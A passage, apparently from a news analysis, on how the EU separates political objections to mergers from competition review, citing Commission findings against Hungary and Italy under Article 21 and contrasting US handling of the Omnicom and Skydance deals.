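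This division lets an elected government object to a merger on political grounds without making the competition review political. It also exposes the government's reasons to scrutiny. According to MLex (2026), which saw a draft before publication, states would have to identify "specific risks to a fundamental interest of society" and provide evidence. They could not use public security as an excuse to protect the national economy or a favored company.

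Governments have tried to do that. MLex reports that the Commission has found five breaches of Article 21. In one, Hungary blocked an Austrian group's purchase of insurance businesses from Aegon in 2021. In July 2025 the Commission also said that Italy may have broken the rules when it cited public security to impose conditions on UniCredit's bid for another Italian bank, Banco BPM. The Commission can suspend a national measure while it investigates. Neither Omnicom nor Skydance had that protection when US officials set terms for their mergers.
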